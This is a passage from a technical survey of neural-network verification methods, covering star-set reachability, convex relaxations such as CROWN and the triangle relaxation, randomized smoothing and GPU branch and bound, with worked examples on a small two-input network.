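Computing better bounds also takes time, so *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) computes them in stages. The verifier starts with interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest values of each neuron's inputs. This is fast but ignores how those inputs are related. The verifier then uses a slower method, maximising and minimising z with linear programs, only where a better bound could improve the encoding.

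Suppose the two-input network had another layer, with a neuron whose input is y − 3. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 + 2 = 4 on y, so the neuron's input could be as high as 1 and the neuron would need a δ. Solving the linear program gives a tighter upper bound of 3, so the neuron is never active and needs no δ. Loose bounds in an early layer also loosen the bounds in all later layers.

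### Exact reachable sets

The methods so far search for one counterexample. Another approach computes every output that the permitted inputs can produce and checks whether any of these outputs is forbidden. For a ReLU network and an input set described by linear inequalities, the exact output set is a union of finitely many pieces, each also described by linear inequalities.

*Star sets* are a convenient way to store these pieces. A star consists of a centre c, a list of vectors v₁, …, vₘ and linear constraints P on coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. It contains every point c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients satisfy P. To pass a star through the linear part of a layer, a verifier applies the weights and biases to the centre and only the weights to the vectors, leaving P unchanged. According to Liu and colleagues, this takes less computation than transforming a set stored as a list of inequalities.

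*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes the exact algorithm for ReLU layers, which handles the neurons one at a time. If a neuron's input z has the same sign throughout a star, the star stays whole. If both signs occur, the star splits into a part with z ≥ 0, whose points are unchanged, and a part with z ≤ 0, whose points have the neuron's coordinate set to 0.

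In the two-input network, the input square is a star with centre (0, 0), vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between −1 and 1. The first layer turns the vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Splitting at z₁ = 0 leaves the right half unchanged and flattens the left half onto the line a₁ = 0. Splitting both parts at z₂ = 0 gives four pieces:

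| Active neurons | Set of (a₁, a₂) | Outputs y |
|---|---|---|
| both | triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | 0 to 2 |
| first only | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | 0 to 2 |
| second only | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) | 0 to 2 |
| neither | the point (0, 0) | 0 |

The reachable outputs are therefore exactly the numbers from 0 to 2. This range answers the query for every threshold, whereas the other methods would start a new search for each. The coefficients still refer to the original inputs, here α₁ = x₁ and α₂ = x₂, so the stars also describe all the counterexamples. For y ≥ 1.5, the counterexamples in the "both active" piece are the inputs with 2x₁ ≥ 1.5 and |x₂| ≤ x₁.

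The main computational burden is the number of stars. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which adapts the method to image networks, gives a worst case of 2ᴺ stars after one ReLU layer with N values. However, the algorithm follows only patterns that permitted inputs produce, so the number stays lower when the network has few inputs, as with the region-counting algorithm in the previous section. A smaller input set also crosses fewer boundaries, and *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) found in experiments that the number of stars depends on the input set's volume. Deciding whether a star needs to split also takes substantial computation, because finding the exact range of z over the star requires solving linear programs.

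### What slows each method, and where they remain in use

All four approaches have an exponential worst case, but the bottleneck differs. For Reluplex and Marabou, it is the number of search states, each of which may require thousands of simplex steps. SAT-based solvers slow down when conflicts involve many neurons, because the resulting long clauses rule out little of the search space. Integer programming slows down as more neurons are unstable and their bounds are looser, and star sets slow down as the number of pieces grows. Large images with large tolerances are hard for all four because many neurons are then unstable. On such queries, verifiers that bound many cases in parallel on graphics processors have largely replaced them (see the section on branch and bound).

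The older methods are still used in newer tools and on smaller problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the entrants' descriptions of their tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on bound propagation but uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with tight bounds computed beforehand. NeuralSAT, which came second, combines clause learning with bounds on the network.

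Two further entrants, nnenum and NNV, are built on star sets. NNV first tries random inputs to find a counterexample, then overestimates the reachable sets, and computes the exact sets only if the overestimates fail to prove the property. The first two steps take less computation and settle many queries without exact splitting.

Marabou was not among the seven ranked tools in 2025, though it came second in 2023. Its main strength is the range of queries it accepts. A user can add linear constraints on any variable, including hidden neurons, and can combine several networks. Wu and colleagues describe a robot-navigation study that used k copies of a control network, one per time step, to check whether the robot could return to its starting state. Marabou found such infinite loops where gradient-based searches had found none, and some also occurred on the real robot. In this logic, the query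 is a conjunction with k network predicates. The robot's controller has few inputs, so Marabou could divide the input region into parts and search them in parallel.

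## Incomplete verification by relaxing the network

All the exact methods in the previous section may have to consider exponentially many cases. Incomplete verifiers avoid this by not splitting the problem into cases. They replace the network with a *relaxation*, a simpler set that contains every input-output pair the network can produce and possibly some it can't, and then bound the output over that set. Albarghouthi describes this as executing the network on an infinite set of inputs instead of a single one.

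If the largest output in the relaxation is 3, no real output exceeds 3, because the relaxation contains every real output. This proves y < c for every c above 3. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the argument, which is that the maximum over a set can't be smaller than the maximum over a part of it. But a bound of 3 doesn't settle whether y < 2.5. The values between 2.5 and 3 may come from real inputs, which would make the property false, or only from points that the relaxation added. The bound doesn't distinguish these cases, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

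### Intervals and triangles

Interval arithmetic is the fastest relaxation. On the two-input network, it gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 4. An output of 4 is impossible because it would need z₁ = z₂ = 2, which requires x₂ to be both 1 and −1, but interval arithmetic can't rule it out.

The *triangle relaxation* relates each ReLU's output a to its input z. For an unstable neuron with bounds l < 0 < u, it replaces a = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

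a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The relaxation replaces the graph of ReLU between l and u with the triangle whose corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. (A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.) Stable neurons are already linear and need no relaxation, so the whole network becomes one linear program. An integer-programming solver starts from the same program when it lets every δ take fractional values.

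In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the third inequality is a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding it up for both neurons gives

y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This proves y < 3.5, which interval bounds cannot, but it does not settle whether y < 2.5, even though the true maximum is 2. The relaxation reaches its maximum at the input (1, 0), with both ReLU outputs at 1.5. Both neurons receive 1 there, so the triangle allows outputs up to 1.5, while the true outputs are both 1.

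The triangle depends on l and u, so better bounds make it smaller. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* starts with interval bounds, adds the query itself to the linear program, and then minimises and maximises every neuron's input. For y ≥ 2.5, the inequality y ≤ x₁ + 2 gives x₁ ≥ 0.5. Since x₂ is between −1 and 1, both z₁ and z₂ are then at least −0.5. With l = −0.5, the upper side of the triangle becomes a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, so

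y ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This contradicts y ≥ 2.5 and proves the property without a split. The proof took four extra linear programs, two for each neuron, so a network with a million neurons would need two million in every round.

### Propagating linear bounds backwards

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, computes bounds without a linear-programming solver. DeepPoly, which another group developed, is mathematically identical, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, point out. Both keep one line above each ReLU and one line below it:

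λz ≤ a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope λ of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1. An upper bound on an output then takes five steps:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each one that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Replace each z with the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect terms.
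4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Maximise the resulting linear function by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the function larger.

A lower bound works the same way with the two lines exchanged and a minimum at the end. On the two-input network, step 2 turns y = a₁ + a₂ into z₁/2 + z₂/2 + 2, and step 3 turns this into x₁ + 2. The bound is tighter than the interval bound because x₂ cancels. Inserting the largest value of each z before step 3 would have given 4 again.

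The lines depend on each neuron's l and u, which the method computes by the same procedure, with that neuron as the output. It therefore works through the layers from first to last, making a backward pass from each. For m layers of n neurons, each pass handles a whole layer at once and takes on the order of mn³ steps, because it multiplies n × n matrices through up to m layers. The m passes together take on the order of m²n³ steps. For a network with more than 10,000 neurons, Zhang and colleagues computed a certified bound in about a minute on one processor core.

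Smooth activation functions only need different lines. Suppose a sigmoid neuron's input lies between 0 and 2, where the sigmoid curves downwards. The straight line between the two endpoints lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. With the tangent at z = 1, this gives roughly

0.500 + 0.190z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.535 + 0.197z

The lines are never more than 0.05 apart. If the input range includes both negative and positive values, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at a positive point, which a binary search finds. Nobody knows whether exact verification of sigmoid networks is decidable, but Zhang and colleagues needed only about 20% more time to compute a sound bound for a sigmoid network than for a ReLU network.

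### Choosing the lower slope

Older methods gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, list three of them: Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify. With parallel lines, the reachable set is a *zonotope*, which is a star set whose only constraints keep each coefficient between −1 and 1. An unstable neuron adds one coefficient e for its position between the two lines. In the example, a = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2 for each neuron, so

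y = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2

This ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound equals the triangle's, but the lower bound is worse than the 0 that intervals give.

CROWN sets the slope λ of each neuron's lower line to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues used it to certify tolerances about 20% larger than Fast-Lin's on a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and 26% larger on a seven-layer image classifier. Computing times roughly doubled but stayed under 25 seconds per image.

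The relaxation with the smallest area doesn't always give the best bound. In the example, u = |l|, so the rule sets λ = 1 for both neurons and gives y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≥ −2, which is worse than the zonotope bound. If both neurons use the same slope λ, the lower bound is y ≥ 2λx₁ ≥ −2λ, so λ = 0 gives the true minimum, 0.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as parameters to optimise, a method now known as α-CROWN (α is the paper's symbol for the slope). The method computes how the bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that improves it, resets any slope outside the range 0 to 1 to the nearest end, and repeats. In the example, this drives λ from 1 down to 0. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time without affecting soundness. The computation resembles ordinary network training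 and runs on the same graphics hardware, where it can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

If l and u are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the triangle's linear program. Optimised slopes can give a tighter bound because they also improve l and u. Suppose the two-input network has one more neuron, t = ReLU(y + 0.5), and its final output is t − y, which is always 0.5 because y is never negative. With λ = 1 in the first layer, the computed range of y is −2 to 3, so the new neuron's input ranges from −1.5 to 3.5 and the neuron counts as unstable. A linear program with these bounds allows t − y to reach 1.4. Optimising the slopes raises the computed lower bound on y to 0, so the new neuron is always active and the bound on t − y is 0.5. Interval arithmetic also finds y ≥ 0 in a network this small. The linear program can't improve l and u itself because its constraints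 would no longer be linear if l and u were variables.

Lower slopes don't affect the bound y ≤ 3, however, because both output weights are positive and only the upper lines enter.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A ReLU satisfies a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. The last equation contains products of variables. The *semidefinite relaxation* of Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang introduces a new variable for each product and requires the matrix of these products to be positive semidefinite. This condition means the entries could be averages of products under some probability distribution, so the relaxation in effect lets the neurons take random values, provided the equations hold on average.

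This is enough to prove y < 2.5. Write each output as a = z/2 + r. The equation a(a − z) = 0 then becomes r² = z²/4, and on average

r₁² + r₂² = (z₁² + z₂²)/4 = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 ≤ 1

Hence r₁ + r₂ is at most √2 on average, and y = x₁ + r₁ + r₂ is at most 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. Two separate triangles allow r₁ and r₂ to be 1 each, whereas here their sum is limited.

For n neurons, the matrix has about n² entries. Baader and colleagues note that such methods gain tightness but lose efficiency. Salman and colleagues write that it is unclear how to extend this method to other nonlinear operations, such as max-pooling, which image networks use to take the largest of several values.

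### The barrier for one neuron at a time

CROWN, zonotopes and the triangle's linear program all relax each activation function separately. Salman and colleagues put these methods into one framework and study how tight their bounds can be. Some of the verifiers solve the relaxed problem directly, while others solve its *dual*, a companion problem in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound. For common activation functions, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the two approaches have the same best bound. No ReLU verifier in the framework can therefore give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation with the best possible l and u for every neuron.

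To find out whether this limit matters in practice, they computed it. This took a linear program for each bound of each neuron and more than 22 CPU-years in total. They measured the *robust error*, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some permitted change. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, because every success is a genuine counterexample. A verifier gives an upper bound, because every image it certifies is safe. The table is for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each:

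| Training | Tolerance | Attack | Integer programming | Best relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| on attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| with a relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first row, integer programming certified 86.5% of the images and the best relaxation certified 73.6%. So nearly 13% of the images were provably safe, but no method in the framework could prove it. In the first three rows, the best relaxation improved on the fast one by about 10 percentage points, which closed only a small part of the gap between the fast relaxation and the attack. Faster or better solvers for the same relaxation could not have closed the rest. The ranges in the integer-programming column come from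 a one-hour time limit.

The last row differs because training had already taken a relaxation into account (see the section on training). The barrier therefore depends on the network as well as the relaxation, and it may be much weaker for other networks with similar accuracy.

Methods outside the framework, such as the semidefinite relaxation and adding the query to the linear program, can pass the barrier. Adding the query falls outside the framework because Salman and colleagues bound each neuron without using the query.

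### Relaxing more than one variable at a time

Salman and colleagues trace part of the looseness to relaxing each layer over a box, which treats the inputs of different neurons as independent. On the two-input network, z₁ and z₂ actually fill the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, not the whole square. Over the diamond, the two outputs satisfy

a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1

The two triangles together give the same inequality with 2 in place of 1. The joint version implies y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, and this bound is exact. The joint inequality would be false over the full square, since z₁ = z₂ = 2 gives a₁ + a₂ = 4, so the tighter bound depends on knowing how the two inputs are related.

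*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced constraints of this kind and called them k-ReLU, where k is the number of neurons in a group. Larger groups give tighter bounds but take much longer to compute. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) approximates the convex hull of a group (the smallest convex set that contains all its real behaviours) instead of computing it exactly. This makes the method faster and extends it to any activation function. On ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks, it verified up to 14%, 30% and 34% more images, respectively, than earlier work.

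A *cutting plane* is an inequality that cuts off impossible points while keeping all real ones. The original CROWN can't use cutting planes because it allows only one upper and one lower line per neuron. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) extends bound propagation to arbitrary cutting planes. Its cuts come from an integer-programming solver, so they are generic, and the paper leaves open whether cuts designed for neural networks would be stronger or faster to find.

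A relaxation can also be tighter than the triangle without grouping neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each neuron separately, but in terms of its individual inputs instead of only their weighted sum. In the example, the first neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is at most 1 + x₂ because x₁ ≤ 1. Similarly, the second neuron's output is at most 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 2, again the exact maximum. In the paper's experiments, a fast propagation algorithm with such inequalities did better than the best possible result under the barrier.

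On the two-input network, the methods compare as follows:

| Relaxation | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y | Proves y < 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 4 | no |
| Zonotope | −1 | 3 | no |
| CROWN with its standard slopes | −2 | 3 | no |
| CROWN with optimised slopes | 0 | 3 | no |
| Triangle, linear program | 0 | 3 | no |
| Semidefinite | 0 | 2.41 | yes |
| One neuron in terms of all its inputs | 0 | 2 | yes |
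| Both neurons together | 0 | 2 | yes |
| True range | 0 | 2 | yes |

### What convex relaxations can express

A loose bound may be the fault of the network, since different networks can compute the same function. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1, but intervals give 0 to 2. Perhaps another network for |x| would give exact interval bounds. Baader and colleagues study this question for continuous piecewise linear functions. They call a relaxation precise for a network if its bounds are exact on every input box, and ask for which functions some network has this property. For functions of one input, they report:

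| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| CROWN or DeepPoly with one fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Several neurons together | yes | yes | yes |

So no network for |x| has exact interval bounds on every box. But the triangle relaxation is exact for the network above, because its two upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1.

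Baader and colleagues prove that if a relaxation bounds each ReLU's output only in terms of its own weighted sum z, no finite ReLU network for the two-input function max(x₁, x₂) gets exact bounds on every box. This holds even though the function is increasing in both inputs, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range. The usual network computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Relaxing the ReLU in terms of x₁ and x₂, instead of only their difference, gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ and hence the exact maximum.

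The theorem concerns exact bounds, but an earlier result that Baader and colleagues cite covers approximate ones. For every continuous function on a bounded region and every ε > 0, there is a ReLU network that computes the function to within a small error and whose interval bounds are also correct to within ε. So even the weakest relaxation is enough for a suitable network if a small error is acceptable. In practice, it is difficult to find such a network by training, and the earlier result gives no limit on its size.

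Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, ask whether grouping enough neurons removes the barrier altogether. They consider the strongest relaxation that works layer by layer, which computes the convex hull of each layer's behaviour with all its neurons together. It is exact for max(x₁, x₂) and for the two-input network. Their counterexample takes inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

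u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

output = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

The input (−1, −1) gives (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains these two points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. No input reaches (1, 1), because when u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The true minimum of the output is 1, so the output always stays above 0.5, but no layer-by-layer convex relaxation can prove this. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the error at least 1,000.

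Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't help in general. If a relaxation covers 90% of the layers at once, for example, Mao and colleagues separate the two parts of the network with extra layers that pass u₁ and u₂ on unchanged. With enough extra layers, no group relaxed together covers both parts, and the relaxation again allows the same impossible point. This works for every fraction below 100%, and the result extends to sigmoid and tanh. At 100%, the relaxation is exact, but computing it is as hard as the original problem.

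For every network, an equivalent one exists whose bounds are exact under the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation. Grouping neurons helps here, because under the triangle relaxation no such equivalent exists even for the maximum of two numbers. However, the construction adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, so building it requires already knowing the answer, and it can't serve as a verification method. A verifier can instead recover completeness by splitting the problem into cases, which the next section explains.

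### Why a fast verifier must sometimes answer "unknown"

The theorem of Mao and colleagues holds whether or not P equals NP, but it covers only convex relaxations. NP-completeness limits every polynomial-time method, assuming P does not equal NP.

If P ≠ NP, every sound polynomial-time verifier fails to prove some true properties. The reduction from 3SAT turns a formula into a network property that is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A polynomial-time verifier that answered "holds" for every true property and for no false one would therefore decide 3SAT in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

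A fast verifier that never answers "unknown" would imply P = NP only if its "holds" and "violated" answers were all correct. Requiring only the "holds" answers to be correct is not enough, because a fast program can meet that requirement by always answering "violated".

The triangle relaxation fails on these networks because it readmits inputs that the Boolean gadget ReLU(r − ½) + ReLU(½ − r) − ½ excludes, such as r = ½. At r = ½, both ReLUs receive 0. For r between 0 and 1, their inputs range from −½ to ½, so the triangle allows each ReLU to output ¼ when it receives 0, and the gadget's output can then be 0. Since the all-½ input satisfies every clause, the relaxed query has a solution for every 3SAT formula, and the verifier returns "unknown" for every unsatisfiable one.

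Solving for tighter bounds doesn't help if the three literals in each clause use different variables. Any single input can then be 0 or 1 with the others at ½, and every clause still counts as satisfied. The range of each gadget's input therefore doesn't shrink.

### Attack search

Relaxations can prove that a property holds but can't show that it fails. Attacks do the opposite, by searching for an input that violates the property. The most common attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), starts at a point in the permitted region and takes many small steps, each in the direction that moves the output fastest toward a violation. If a step leaves the region, PGD moves back to the nearest permitted point.

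For the query y ≥ 1.5 on the two-input network, suppose PGD starts at (0.2, 0.1). Both neurons are active there, so y = 2x₁ = 0.4 and only increasing x₁ raises y. Three steps of 0.25 lead to (0.95, 0.1), where y = 1.9, a counterexample. If PGD starts at (−0.5, 0.2) instead, both neurons are inactive and y is 0 at every nearby point. The gradient is therefore zero, so PGD never moves and misses the counterexample (1, 0).

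Gokavarapu and colleagues describe it as a common mistake to infer that a network is robust from a failed attack, because the failure of a heuristic search doesn't establish a claim about all inputs. Starting the attack from several random points makes it less likely to fail, but a failure still doesn't prove robustness.

Experiments by Salman and colleagues suggest how much attacks miss. For the network in the last row of their table, integer programming established a robust error of exactly 14.45%, while PGD found errors or counterexamples for 13.39% of the images, missing about one in fourteen of the vulnerable ones. For another network, with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, PGD reached 11.51%, although the true figure was at least 14.36%. Attacks therefore often estimate the robust error well, but a verifier is needed to determine how much they underestimate it.

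An attack and a relaxation together bound the true share of robust images. The gap between the bounds is the share that neither method settles. On the ordinary network at tolerance 0.02, the attack and the best relaxation left about 16% of the images undecided.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f returns most often when random Gaussian noise is added to x. Salman and colleagues leave this method outside their framework because it certifies robustness only with high probability.

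The guarantee rests on a theorem that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose that f returns the winning class with probability at least p > ½. Then g returns the same class for every input within Euclidean distance

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The reason is that a small shift of x moves the noise distribution only slightly, so it can't change the probability of any class by much.

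The theorem is exact, but nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method runs f on many noisy copies of x and derives a lower limit for p that is correct with, say, 99.9% probability. If f assigns all of 1,000 copies the same class, this limit is 0.993 and the certified distance is 1.23. Certifying a larger distance requires more samples or more noise, and more noise makes the images harder to classify. The method doesn't use the network's weights, so it works for any architecture and for many networks that are too large for relaxations.

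The certificate applies to g, not to f. Suppose f is wrong only in a tiny region very close to x. The noise almost never lands there, so p is close to 1 and g is certifiably robust, even though f has a counterexample in that region. Smoothing therefore leaves the query about f undecided. Anyone who relies on the certificate has to deploy g, which runs the network many times for every prediction.

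## How branch and bound turns incomplete verifiers into complete ones

CROWN and the triangle relaxation both give y ≤ 3 on the two-input network, so neither can settle whether y ≥ 2.5 is possible. *Branch and bound* settles it by dividing the permitted inputs into cases and bounding each case separately. The bounds improve because fixing a ReLU's phase replaces its triangle with a single exact line. Reluplex and integer programming also split on phases, but they examine each case with simplex steps or linear programs. The verifiers in this section instead use bound propagation, which gives looser bounds but is much faster, so they can examine thousands of cases per second.

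### The loop

The verifier keeps a list of open cases. At first the list has one entry, the whole set of permitted inputs. For a query of the form y ≥ c, the verifier repeats four steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute an upper bound on y for it.
2. If the bound is below c, close the case, because it contains no counterexample.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a promising input. If the output is at least c, stop and return "violated".
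4. Otherwise, split the case in two and put both parts on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds. The relaxation can suggest the input for step 3. CROWN's bound is a linear function of the inputs, and *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) runs the network on the input where this function is most favourable to a violation. For y ≥ 1.5 on the two-input network, the bound x₁ + 2 is largest where x₁ = 1. One such input is (1, 0), where the network outputs 2. This input is a counterexample, so the loop stops without splitting.

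For y ≥ 2.5 the loop has to split twice:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| all inputs | x₁ + 2 | 3 | split on z₁ |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | closed |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3 | split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | closed |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 | closed |

The cases form a tree with three leaves, and the proof takes five bounds. Trying every activation pattern would take only four linear programs, so branch and bound saves nothing on a network this small. It helps when cases close long before all their neurons are fixed, as z₁ ≤ 0 did here.

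The same loop works for queries that use several copies of a network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to properties such as global robustness, which compare the network's outputs on different inputs. Earlier relaxations for these properties could only return "unknown" when their bounds were too loose. On 817 problems, the paper's tool, SABRE, solved more than the baselines did.

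### Splitting neurons or inputs

*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on networks that control physical systems, describes a case as a subset of the inputs paired with a set of ReLUs whose phases are fixed. A verifier can therefore split a case by fixing another ReLU's phase or dividing the input subset.

Input splitting also proves y < 2.5 with five bounds. Cutting x₁ at 0 gives a bound of 1.33 for the lower half and 2.67 for the upper half. Because 2.67 is above 2.5, the upper half needs another cut at x₁ = 0.5, which gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. The choice of input matters, since cutting x₂ at 0 first would have left both halves with a bound of 2.67.

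Smaller input boxes tighten the bounds on every neuron at once, so input splitting suits networks with few inputs. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* lists the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, among the benchmarks that call for input splitting. The method works poorly for images. A small colour image has 3,072 input values, so halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, and halving the range of a single value barely changes the output bound.

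Several current tools use both kinds of split. PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both simultaneously, according to the tool descriptions reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

Neuron splits have another advantage when a property holds with no margin. The largest output of the two-input network is exactly 2, so the query y > 2 is unsatisfiable. The neuron tree above proves this, because all three leaves have a bound of 2. Input splitting never does. However often the verifier cuts the square, some box contains the corner (1, 1). Suppose this box has width w in x₁ and v in x₂, and is small enough that z₁ is always positive. Then z₂ ranges from −w to v, and at the corner, where a₂ is really 0, the triangle allows

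a₂ = vw/(v + w)

The bound on y is therefore at least 2 + vw/(v + w), which is above 2 for every box of positive size. Input splitting with such bounds can prove y < 2.001, but not y ≤ 2.

### Split constraints as multipliers

Fixing a ReLU as active adds two constraints, a = z and z ≥ 0. CROWN can use the equation but not the inequality, because its last step optimises over the whole input box. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same two expressions as in the two-input network. Knowing that x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 does not help CROWN bound x₁ + x₂.

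The loss can be severe. Proving the property y > −1 requires a lower bound on y. When both neurons are active, y = 2x₁, and the minimum of 2x₁ over the whole square is −2, which is too low to prove the property. But 2x₁ also equals z₁ + z₂, and both terms are non-negative in this case, so y is at least 0.

Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, brings the missing inequalities in through *multipliers*. For any numbers β₁ ≥ 0 and β₂ ≥ 0, subtracting β₁z₁ and β₂z₂ can only lower the value, because neither z is negative. Hence

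y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂ = (2 − β₁ − β₂)x₁ − (β₁ − β₂)x₂

With both multipliers at 0, the bound is −2, the same as CROWN's. With both at 1, the inputs cancel and the bound is 0, which is exact. For a neuron fixed as inactive, the constraint is z ≤ 0, so its term changes sign. In a deeper network, the method adds each term when the backward pass reaches the split neuron's layer.

Every choice of non-negative multipliers gives a valid bound, just as every choice of lower slopes does in α-CROWN. The verifier can therefore improve slopes and multipliers together by gradient steps and stop after any step. Wang and colleagues use 20 steps. They prove that, for fixed bounds on the hidden neurons, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the triangle's linear program with the split constraints included. Optimising the hidden bounds as well can give a tighter bound than that program. But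 in their experiments, recomputing all hidden bounds for every case took too long, so they computed these bounds once at the root and then updated only those of the split neurons. This gave looser bounds but a faster search on most networks.

All cases share the same weights, so a graphics processor can bound many of them in one batch of matrix operations. On three small image classifiers, called Base, Wide and Deep, Wang and colleagues split 1,024 cases at a time. Batch sizes in their other experiments ranged from 4,096 down to 8, which they used for a residual network, because larger networks need more memory per case.

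Each classifier came with 100 properties and a limit of one hour per property. For Base, the averages were:

| Verifier | Branches | Seconds | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear programs | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% |
| bound propagation without multipliers | 119,523 | 695 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, same branching rule as the linear programs | 509,609 | 226 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, better branching rule | 208,018 | 118 | 3% |

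The linear-program verifier handled about 0.4 branches per second, while β-CROWN with the same branching rule handled about 2,250. Hardware may account for part of this difference, since the figures for the older verifiers are those their developers published. Graphics processors don't explain all of it, because β-CROWN remained competitive when Wang and colleagues ran it on an ordinary processor. The graphics processor made it at least twice as fast on these small networks.

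The branch counts for Base are hard to compare across rows, because a slow verifier explores few branches before it times out. Deep shows the effect of the multipliers more clearly, since the verifiers finished on almost every property. The older verifier, which has no multipliers, used 2,455 branches and 106 seconds on average, while β-CROWN used 205 branches and 6 seconds. The two verifiers also differ in how they optimise the hidden bounds, so the multipliers may not account for all of the gain.

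By 2026, batched branch and bound on graphics processors had become common. Ladner and colleagues list it as a feature of PyRAT, the research tool Bright and the new verifier vibecheck. Vibecheck's developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

### Choosing which neuron to split

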